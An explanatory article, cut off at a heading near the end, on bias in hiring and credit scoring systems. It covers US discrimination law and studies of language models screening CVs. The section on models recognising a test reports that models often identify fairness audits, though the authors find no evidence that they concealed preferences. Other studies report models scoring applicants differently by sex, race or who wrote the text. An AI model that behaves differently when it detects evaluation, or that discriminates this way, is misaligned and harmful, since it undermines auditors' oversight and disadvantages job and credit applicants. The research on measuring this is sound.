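# Bias in organisational AI systems, and the conflicts between fairness, transparency and accountability

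## How organisations score people, and the terms used to judge them

Employers and lenders use software to help decide whom to hire, promote or let go, and whom to lend to and at what price. The software turns recorded facts about a person into a score, ranking or recommendation, which a manager or an automatic rule then acts on. In 2023 guidance, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, described such tools being used in hiring, performance evaluation, promotion and termination.

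*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes how individual loan officers decided who was creditworthy in the 1950s and 1960s, which left room for personal prejudice. Witnesses told Congress that some lenders required single women to find a male co-signer for a mortgage. A formula that applies the same rules to every application limits that kind of prejudice. It can still disadvantage people by race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait (a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination), even when nobody intends it.

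Critics and regulators therefore want these systems to be fair, open to scrutiny and accountable. These aims usually support one another, but they can conflict. For example, a lender needs to know its applicants' race to check whether it treats racial groups alike. But the US credit rules that Kumar and colleagues describe bar lenders outside the mortgage market from asking about race, with a little-used exception for self-testing.

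### One application, from record to record

Suppose a retail chain hires a few hundred shop supervisors a year and buys a system to screen applicants. The chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people. The company that built the system is the vendor.

The system starts with old applications, joined to the chain's records of the people it hired. Someone then chooses a target, which is the recorded outcome that the model will predict. The target could be whether an applicant was hired or whether they were rated highly after a year. This choice determines whether the model learns to reproduce the decisions of past recruiters or the ratings given by past managers. In this example, the chain chooses ratings.

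The developer also picks the inputs, such as years of experience, previous job titles and test answers. Some inputs are proxies, which indirectly carry information about a protected trait. A graduation year indicates an applicant's approximate age, and in a segregated city a home address is strong evidence of their race. The developer then fits a model, a formula that captures which combinations of inputs were associated with high ratings in the old records.

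When a new applicant uploads her CV, the system extracts the inputs and the model returns a score of, say, 71 out of 100. The score has no effect until the chain sets a cut-off, which may depend on matters unrelated to her, such as how many interviews the recruiters have time for that month. A recruiter then reviews the scores of the applicants above the cut-off and accepts or overrules the recommendation, which completes the chain's decision.

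If the chain hires her, her manager's rating will enter the data for the next version of the model. If it rejects her, the file shows only the rejection, and nobody at the chain learns how well she would have done the job. The next model therefore learns about job performance only from people whom earlier recruiters and models let through.

Credit and performance systems follow much the same path:

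- A hiring system takes in CVs, test results or interviews, predicts a past hiring or performance outcome, and sorts applicants for an interview or an offer.
- A credit system takes in borrowing and payment history, predicts repayment, and helps to set approval, the credit limit or the interest rate.
- A performance system takes in work records such as sales or completed tasks, often predicts or imitates a manager's rating, and feeds into pay, promotion and dismissal.

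A general-purpose language model that ranks CVs by following a written instruction fits the pattern less well, because the deployer may never have chosen a target.

People made choices at every point on this path. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into problem formulation, data collection, preprocessing, feature selection (the choice of inputs), statistical modelling, testing, and deployment with monitoring. Many of the choices have no correct answer, and each changes the model slightly, so that it treats some applicants differently. Biased data is therefore rarely a full account of what went wrong, because people also decided what to predict, which inputs to use, and where to set the cut-off score.

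### Correct and wrong decisions, counted by group

A screening system can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. In the supervisor example, a "positive" is an applicant who clears the cut-off:

- a true positive clears it and would have earned a high rating;
- a false positive clears it and would not have;
- a true negative falls short and would not have earned a high rating;
- a false negative falls short but would have.

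The errors land on different people. A false positive gives the employer a disappointing supervisor, which it will notice. A false negative costs an applicant a job she would have done well, and the employer will probably never find out. (Credit modellers often predict default instead of repayment. A "positive" is then a bad risk, and the labels swap round.)

Suppose the chain has 100 applicants from each of two groups and, unrealistically, knows how all of them would have turned out, including those it rejected.

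| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would earn a high rating | 60 | 50 |
| True positives | 45 | 32 |
| False positives | 5 | 4 |
| False negatives | 15 | 18 |
| True negatives | 35 | 46 |
| Clear the cut-off | 50 | 36 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts. Here it is 60% for group A and 50% for group B. The selection rate is the share of a group that the organisation hires, approves or promotes or, at this stage, passes on to a recruiter. It is 50% for group A and 36% for group B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B it is 36/50, or 0.72.

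In the same table, 90% of the group A applicants who clear the cut-off would do well, as would 89% of those in group B, so an employer that looks only at the quality of its hires sees almost no difference between the groups. But of the applicants who would do well, 75% in group A clear the cut-off, compared with only 64% in group B. Researchers have built formal fairness criteria on comparisons like these, and the criteria conflict. The base rates may also be wrong, because they measure managers' ratings. If managers underrate group B, the 50 in the top row is too low.

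### The four-fifths rule

The EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978), adopted jointly with three other federal bodies, gave US agencies a rough way to tell a serious gap from a trivial one. Under the four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a group. Group B's ratio of 0.72 would have been below that threshold.

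The agencies called this a rule of thumb. In the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of official questions and answers, they described it as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies, and denied that it was a legal definition or that it permitted 20% discrimination. Two of their examples show where it misleads. In the first, an employer hires three of 20 men and one of ten women. The impact ratio is 0.67, but with only four hires the gap could easily be chance. In the second, a hypothetical ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold. Because nearly everyone passes, the ratio hides the fact that Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.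 On nationwide figures, the agencies would have found adverse impact.

The rule can also miss some disparities. The agencies looked first at the whole selection process, and if the overall result showed no adverse impact, they usually did not examine individual components, such as a scoring tool. They compared men with women, and racial groups with one another, but did not require employers to compare subgroups, such as black women with white men. They reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on either sex or any race was unlikely to have one on a subgroup. A model that combines many inputs could violate that assumption.

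The rule's official standing has changed. On 9 December 2026, the human resources association SHRM reported in *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) that the EEOC had approved a final rule withdrawing the Guidelines. Before the approval, the National Law Review had reported that the withdrawal was planned to take effect in January 2027, and that the EEOC had said it would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines. The impact ratio is still a quick first check, but it never settled whether a practice was lawful.

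### What people mean by "bias"

Disputes about biased systems often go in circles because the parties are using one word for different complaints.

In statistics, bias is systematic error, which means that estimates consistently miss in the same direction. If the model predicts that 40% of group B will earn high ratings and 50% do, it is biased against group B in this sense. More data of the same kind will not necessarily correct the bias.

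Many people use "bias" to mean unequal outcomes, such as the 50% and 36% in the table. A model can produce that gap without statistical bias if it accurately predicts a difference that exists in the records. Whether the records are a sound measure of merit is a separate question, and often what people actually disagree about.

Unequal treatment concerns how a system handles individuals, such as when two applicants submit the same CV under different names and one gets a lower score. Researchers look for this with a name-swap test, which submits applications that differ only in the name. Unequal treatment may not appear in overall selection rates, because a system could mark down women for one job and men for another and still select both at the same overall rate.

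Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion that depends on the statute, the trait, the evidence and the employer's or lender's justification. A large gap in selection rates may be lawful if the employer can justify the practice that produces it, and even a small gap may be unlawful if an employer caused it on purpose.

### Fairness, transparency and accountability

Fairness concerns how a system's benefits and mistakes are distributed among people. It includes whether the system treats similar applicants alike, and whether one group receives more of the refusals or errors than the deployer can justify. People who agree on this definition can still disagree about which applicants are similar.

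Transparency means giving people the information they need to understand or check a decision, and what they need depends on who they are. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why, and in the United States the lender must give her an adverse action notice stating the specific reasons. A regulator wants to see patterns across many decisions. The 1978 Guidelines called for employers to keep records, available for inspection, of their selection procedures' impact by race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer had no such records and employed too few people from a group, the agencies could infer adverse impact from the missing records. The public, including journalists and researchers, needs figures it can compare across organisations. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 provides such figures by requiring certain lenders to report the race and gender of mortgage applicants and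 to make mortgage data public.

One of these kinds of openness cannot replace another. A lender can give every refused applicant an accurate reason while nobody outside the firm knows how refusals break down by race. A rejected applicant, in turn, cannot learn anything about her own file from a published table of selection rates.

Accountability requires more than disclosure. Someone must be required to justify the decision, someone else must be able to impose a sanction if the justification fails, and the organisation must put the matter right for the person it wronged. Scoring systems make this harder by dividing the work between a vendor and a deployer, who can each blame the other. The vendor knows how the model works, while the deployer chose to use it, set the cut-off and sent the rejection.

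### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law has two main doctrines, which correspond roughly to unequal treatment and unequal outcomes. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait. Examples include a recruiter discarding applications from women and an employer having its software deduct points for being female. Deleting the "sex" field removes that explicit rule but leaves any proxies for sex in place.

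Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination.

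A claim under Title VII goes through three steps. In the first, disparity, the person complaining must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. An unbalanced workforce is not enough, because the imbalance might come from who applied or from another part of the process. Kumar and colleagues note that in lending cases, courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants instead of raw approval rates. The choice of comparison group can decide the case. In the table above, the impact ratio is 0.72 for all applicants but 0.85 for only those who would have done well.

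The employer must then show that the practice is, in the statute's words, "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". For a scoring system, this would usually mean evidence that the scores predict something that matters in the job. How much evidence the employer needs is now in dispute. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that any rational business purpose should be enough. This is a legal opinion, not a court ruling, and is part of a wider federal retreat from the disparate-impact doctrine.

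An employer that has justified a practice can still lose at the last step if the person complaining shows that it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. In 2024, Black and colleagues described broadly similar tests for housing and credit, though the Supreme Court had never confirmed that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main credit discrimination statute, allows such claims. They also point to disagreement over how well the alternative must work. On the strictest reading it must be equally effective, while some authorities accept one that is slightly less effective or costs somewhat more. For a model, the strict reading means the same accuracy with a smaller difference in selection rates. Finding such a model takes data, technical skill and knowledge of how the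 original was built, and a rejected applicant rarely has any of these.

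## Hiring tools: past decisions as training data and language models as screeners

A screening tool can pick up bias from the employer's history or from outside the organisation. A model trained on a company's old applications learns the patterns in its recruiters' past decisions. A general-purpose language model has not been trained on those applications, and its developer chose the text and training that shape its answers, usually without any particular job in mind.

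### Copying earlier choices

Amazon abandoned the best-known attempt to learn from past hiring. Dastin (2018) reported the project's history for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five people familiar with it. From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from CVs sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men.

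By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and more to verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' CVs.

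A model can reach this result without any field for sex. It gives weight to terms that distinguish the CVs of past recruits from the rest. Nearly every software developer lists programming languages, so those terms are little help, and the model relies on rarer words. If most past recruits were men, words typical of men's CVs will correlate with success whether or not they relate to the work. Amazon edited the programs to treat the offending terms neutrally, but Dastin's sources said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort people. Removing the proxies that someone has noticed is a weak remedy when there are thousands of possible ones.

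The project failed because of bias and also because the models recommended unqualified people, with almost random results. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence of how a model learns bias from skewed hiring data, but nobody has shown that a particular woman was denied a job because of the tool.

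Because a company never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, a model trained on its records has the least information about the kinds of applicant the company has usually rejected. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested a model designed to seek out such applicants, using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

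Li and colleagues compared two models for selecting applicants to interview. The standard model estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and selected those with the highest estimates. The exploring model selected those with the highest plausible chance, given how uncertain each estimate was. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated 10% chance, but the records contain hundreds of people like the first and only a handful like the second. The first applicant's true chance might plausibly be as high as 12%, and the second's as high as 20%. The exploring model selects the second applicant for interview and adds the outcome to its data, so its next estimate for similar people is less uncertain.

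| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees who are hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models were better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, and both selected more women. The standard model more than halved the share of black and Hispanic candidates selected, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the standard model's.

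These results are estimates from old records, and neither model chose real interviewees. Many of the people the models picked had never had an interview, so Li and colleagues inferred their outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar records. That works only if recruiters were not acting on useful information missing from the data. This assumption is fairly safe here because the recruiters never met the applicants, and applicants who passed a strict recruiter did no better at interview than those who passed a lenient one. A more serious limit is that the models predict who was hired, which reflects the judgement of the company's own interviewers, and Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small group of recruits.

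The exploring model would also create a disparity by selecting black and Hispanic people, who submitted 13% of applications, for interview at nearly twice the average rate. Its inputs included race and sex, which could prompt a disparate treatment claim in the United States. A version without those inputs still selected more black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

### How a language model screens a CV

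An employer can now screen CVs with a general-purpose language model, which requires no hiring records. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many organisations use such models as the developer supplies them, though reliable figures are hard to find.

The employer's software puts together a prompt, a block of text containing an instruction, the job description and one or more CVs. The software then extracts a decision, a score or a ranking from the model's reply. Prompts differ a great deal. Some ask only for a "yes" or "no". The prompt in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) listed six criteria, such as relevant experience and seniority, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and told the model in capital letters not to judge candidates on protected traits.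 In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026), models graded each CV on seven criteria, and a fixed formula combined the grades into a score out of 100. A formula at least lets the employer know how much each criterion counts, whereas a model that answers only "yes" or "no" does the weighting internally.

Bias can enter a language model before an employer adopts it. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a large body of text, and links in that text between certain names and kinds of work can carry over into the model's answers. The developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of good replies, a stage called alignment training. This usually discourages openly discriminatory answers, but it may remove a bias, hide it from simple tests, or overcorrect and favour the previously disadvantaged group.

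The employer or vendor can add more bias through the prompt. The prompt sets the role, the criteria and the form of the answer, and each of these can change the result, as can the order of the CVs if there are several. Many models also give different answers to the same prompt on different occasions, so some applicants lose out by chance alone.

### Name-swap tests

Researchers have looked for unequal treatment mainly with name-swap tests, which economists first used on human recruiters. In an early test of language models, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) examined three embedding models, which convert each text into a list of numbers and rank CVs by how closely their numbers match those of the job description. White-associated names had the advantage in 85% of cases and female-associated names in 11%. These percentages don't show how large the advantage was. Embedding models are also a different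 technology from the chat models that later researchers have tested.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a name-swap test on 14 chat models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, they invented four pairs of applicants, making 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model received one applicant at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether to offer a telephone interview.

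The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, favoured white names. In 953 pairs it advanced only the white-named applicant, and in 443 only the black-named one. The difference, 510 pairs, is 2.12% of the total, so a thousand black-named applicants would have received about 21 fewer interviews than a thousand otherwise identical white-named ones. Human recruiters have shown a similar bias. When Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to large US employers, the contact rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for black names. Gao and colleagues use an adjusted figure of 1.6 points.

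Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first overcorrected the bias in the pretraining text and then became more accurate. This fits OpenAI's models, which went from favouring white names to slightly favouring black ones and then to no measurable gap. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and only one of their models, GPT-3.5, dates from 2023, so the earlier part of the trend depends on that model alone. Size may matter as well as age, since the largest gap in favour of black names came from a small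 Meta model, while a much larger one from the same family had none.

An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each request asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people.

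None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, black-associated names received ratings about 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale, which is close to the smallest difference the test could detect. The ranking results were precise enough to rule out a penalty for black names as large as the biggest one in the charity study for hiring, but not for lending or triage. The test also used only 12 basic profiles in each field, so it covers a narrow range of applicants.

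Results for the newest models tested so far are similar. Ul Haq and colleagues added either a name or an explicit statement of sex, ethnicity or origin to 572 CVs from 11 occupations. These additions had no significant effect on the scores or ranks given by GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol. They did have some significant effects on JEV, a much smaller screening model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, but the largest was 0.37 points out of 100.

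### Contrary findings

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reported a less reassuring result in November. The researchers wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. The differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

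The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so their age may explain part of the result, but the choice of question probably explains more. Gao and colleagues asked whom to interview, while Keita and colleagues asked what to pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) put both questions to models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period, using the same CVs. The models were 14% more likely to hire the women, but most offered women less money. An employer that checked only the hiring decisions would have concluded that its tool favoured women.

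The versions in Keita and colleagues' main test also differed in more than a name, since each included a title, pronouns and stereotyped descriptions, such as "empathetic" for a woman and "decisive" for a man. The team tested the wording separately from the other cues on 300 CVs. Masculine wording raised the salary estimate in all eight cases tested. A male name, title and pronouns, with the wording held constant, raised it in only four of the eight, and where that effect was detectable it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap. Part of the apparent response to sex is therefore a response to vocabulary, which can still disadvantage a woman whose referees call her empathetic.

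Prompts can push results in either direction. Keita and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of black and female candidates. A test with a short, artificial prompt may therefore be a poor guide to results with an employer's longer one.

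Random variation also makes bias harder to measure. Ul Haq and colleagues ran the same CVs through each model seven times and compared each run's top five with the top five on average scores. A typical run left out about 30% of the average-score top five with GPT-6 Luna and 18% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Adding a demographic cue removed between 25% and 50% of Luna's original top five, depending on the cue, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of rerunning the model. Random variation could therefore hide a small bias, or look like bias to an auditor who ran the test only once.

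Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested Indian surnames on four models and found that CVs with surnames associated with protected castes and tribes scored no differently overall from CVs with other surnames. Yet one model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same CV. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. With so many combinations of name, job and model, some large differences will occur by chance, so these examples are not proof of caste bias. An employer would still have to explain to Pooja Nadar why she scored 23 points lower.

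### Models that recognise a test

A name-swap test works on human recruiters only if they do not notice it. Language models often identify such a test, at least when it is obvious. In one part of their experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of the same application, each under a different name, and the result was a tie every time. They then asked the models an open question about the purpose of the request, and 89% of the answers described it as a test of fairness or bias.

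The experiment does not support the conclusion that the models were hiding a preference in response to a recognisable test. They also declared a tie every time the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and a tie is the right answer when the applications are the same and the instructions allow one. Every set of identical copies was also a recognisable test, so Vohra and Ravikiran could not separate the two explanations. In either case, an auditor learns almost nothing about a model's behaviour with real applicants by showing it four identical CVs.

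To address this, the researchers disguised the test by giving the models four applications of different quality and rotating the names across them, so that each group had the strongest application equally often. In open answers about a request's purpose, the models mentioned fairness testing only 2% of the time. When given a list of possible purposes instead, they chose fairness testing for 70% of the disguised requests. But they also chose it for 74% of similar requests that did not compare groups, because the list itself had suggested the answer.

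### The order of the candidates

In the disguised rankings, being listed first raised an applicant by about a tenth of a place in a list of four. That was roughly twice the largest demographic effect in those rankings, although the difference between the two was within the margin of error.

The order in which candidates appear has long affected language models' hiring choices, and it still does. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a candidate markedly different chances of selection when the same candidates were reordered. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) found that many models do better when the matching CV is near the top of the list. Roy and colleagues found the opposite. All four of their models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. When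 it came first, two of the models picked it less than half the time, so the weaker applicant was more likely to win.

No general rule about the best position has emerged, so an employer has to test the model and prompt it uses. It can run each comparison in both orders and average the results, as *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) did for pairs of applicants, or it can score each CV in a separate request. Both cost more than ranking a whole batch at once. An uncorrected position effect could also create a disparity between groups where none existed. For example, if the software lists applicants alphabetically, their surnames would affect their rankings, and surnames correlate with ethnicity.

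### Machine-written applications

Applicants now use language models too, so a screening model may favour text like its own. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this on 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common. They removed the opening summary from each CV, had a model write a new one from the rest, and asked the same model which summary was stronger.

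The larger models mostly chose their own summaries over those written by humans. After controlling for length, style and content, Xu and colleagues put the bias at between 67% and 82%. This figure is the chance of a model choosing its own summary minus the chance of it choosing the human's, so 82% means that GPT-4o picked its own about 91 times in 100. Three of the models chose their own summaries even where human judges thought the human summary was better.

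Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two CVs for each of five people, one written by a human and one with a summary written by the screening model. The model had to choose four of the ten. CVs with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than the human-written ones, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting.

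The pattern was weaker and less consistent when models compared their own summaries with those of other models. GPT-4o, for instance, tended to select DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. The simulation compared machine-written text with human-written text. If most applicants use some language model, the advantage of using the employer's model could be much smaller than in the simulation.

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied that situation with newer models. They had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and had nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. The scoring models largely favoured the same writing models. When they were given only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on average. When they were also given the CV, as an employer's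 system normally would be, the largest average gain fell to 0.12. With the CV included, the strongest preference any model showed for its own letters was 0.22 points, and one model showed none.

To see whether such small differences could change a shortlist, Pagan and colleagues gave all 25 stronger candidates letters from one writer and all 25 weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst pairing, 1.8 of the stronger candidates lost their places because of the writer. This setup is extreme, since real applicants would use a mixture of tools. The writer whose letters did worse was a small model of the kind people can run free on their own computers, so the disadvantage might fall on applicants who cannot pay for a better one. Income is not usually a protected trait, and an audit by race and sex might miss this effect.

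"Self-preference" may be a misleading name for some of this. Pagan and colleagues found that measurable features of the writing explained nearly as much of the variation in scores as which model wrote the letter. The most important feature was how closely the letter's meaning matched the job advertisement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of self-preference and attributed an average of 90% of the measured effect to the judging model's uncertainty about which answer was better. That result may not apply to CVs, but it is a reason to treat the largest figures with caution.

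Employers can reduce the effect in any case. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or a machine had written the text, which cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and that of Meta's LLaMA 3.3 from 79% to 30%. Having each model take a majority vote with two very small models cut the bias to 30% and 23% respectively. An employer would need to check that the extra votes did not make the choices worse, because such small models may judge CVs poorly.

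### What a changed name leaves out

A name-swap test can reveal only bias triggered by the name. Keita and colleagues cite experiments in which awards connected with disability lowered GPT-4's ranking of a CV, and in which text in African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs. Graduation years, clubs, languages and career breaks could have similar effects. Hiding applicants' names would not remove any of these cues.

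These tests also do not measure whether a model can identify good applicants, since a model that picked people at random would pass every one of them. Castleman and colleagues therefore built pairs of CVs from 186 real job descriptions, in which one person had all the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified person 96% of the time. Many other models did worse, though larger and newer ones generally did better. The models also did not reliably call a tie between equally qualified people, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran found perfect ties. The results probably differ because Castleman and colleagues had reworded one of the two CVs, so the texts were different even when the qualifications were equal.

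Results also depend on whether a model is asked for a score or a yes-or-no decision. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, one model's average score fell from 72 to 60, but the same model shortlisted every version when asked for a simple decision. A yes-or-no test on such a job could show perfect equality between groups only because nearly everyone passes.

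Finally, most of these experiments test a language model on its own, using invented or borrowed CVs. A vendor's product, such as the software at issue in the US lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, may add filters, a scoring formula and a cut-off, and recruiters then decide how far to follow its output. Real applicants also differ in ways that matched pairs cannot reproduce.

Anzenberg and colleagues came closer to those conditions. They work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and used about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They removed names and other personal details, had nine language models score the CVs, and counted anyone at or above the median score as selected. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 across the models, and only one of the nine met the four-fifths threshold. With GPT-4o, 77% of Asian candidates reached the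 cut-off, compared with 69% of white and 66% of black candidates.

A name-swap test could not have found those gaps, because the models never received the names. But the figures do not show what caused them. Groups of real applicants may differ in experience or in the jobs they apply for, and the models may also have given weight to details that correlate with race. Eightfold's own product did much better, with a lowest ratio of 0.96 and more accurate predictions of who would succeed. However, Eightfold designed that comparison, and it counted candidates as successful if an employer had invited them to an on-site interview, made them an offer or hired them. If recruiters had seen Eightfold's scores when they made those decisions, its predictions would look more accurate than they were.

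## Credit models: thin files and inputs that stand in for race

US credit-scoring formulas do not use an applicant's name, race or sex, so a name-swap test would find no difference in scores. Automatic decisions can also limit personal prejudice. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) cites a study of people who applied for both a car loan and a higher credit card limit in the same year. The study found strong racial discrimination in car lending, where applicants deal with a person, and none in decisions on card limits, which are mostly automatic.

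A formula that ignores race can still produce very different results for different racial groups. Credit records contain less information about some people than about others, and lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Some permitted inputs are also proxies for race.

### Scores that predict less well for some groups

Three private credit bureaus collect reports from US lenders on most consumer loans. Companies such as FICO turn these records into a score, usually between 300 and 850, which ranks people by their risk of falling at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. The score depends mostly on past payments and the amounts owed, but also on the length of the credit history and the variety of loans. Someone with few accounts or a short history has a "thin file".

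Suppose a lender's applicants have an average score of 600, its cut-off is 650, and two applicants each score 700. The first has 15 years of cards and loans on file, and the second has one card, opened last year. An unusually high score is often partly luck, especially in a short record in which nothing has had time to go wrong. A careful lender therefore moves its estimate back towards the average:

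estimate = trust × score + (1 − trust) × average

"Trust" here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in risk; the rest is noise. If the lender trusts the first applicant's score at 0.8, it estimates 0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 600 = 680 and approves the loan. If it trusts the second applicant's score at 0.4, it estimates 640 and refuses. The second applicant would have needed a score of 725 to get the loan, compared with 663 for the first.

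Trust depends on how large the noise is compared with the real differences between applicants. If those differences have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 50 points, trust is 0.8 when the noise is 25 points and 0.4 when it is about 61 points.

A noisy score can also help an applicant. If the same lender set its cut-off at 550, below the average, it would refuse someone who scored 500 on a full record (an estimate of 520) but approve someone who scored 500 on a thin one (an estimate of 560). Thin files do the most harm when lenders want better-than-average applicants. If the lender ignored the noise and applied its cut-off to the raw scores, it would approve both of the applicants who scored 700, but it would make more mistakes about people with thin files.

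Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how uneven the noise is, using credit records of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Their main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who later defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants, whom the researchers identified from names and addresses, than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for the rest.

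Differences in the type of file explained about half of the gap. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default on file, and a past default made later behaviour harder to predict. Most of the remaining gap was among people with no past default. Minority applicants in this group may have less stable incomes, which a credit record does not show, but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

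Blattner and Nelson simulated mortgage lending to estimate how much the noise matters. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others, and the estimated noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants. Making the scores equally precise raised the minority approval rate by eight percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase came from fewer refusals of people whose true risk was low enough to qualify.

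Low-income applicants gained only 0.8 points from the same change, partly because better information also led lenders to refuse people they had wrongly approved. The simulation assumes that lenders know how noisy each score is and adjust for it, as in the worked example. It leaves real differences in risk between the groups unchanged.

Lenders can also respond to uncertainty by sending unclear cases for a second review. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that applicants from groups with noisier records would then face extra checks more often.

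### Better algorithms and new data

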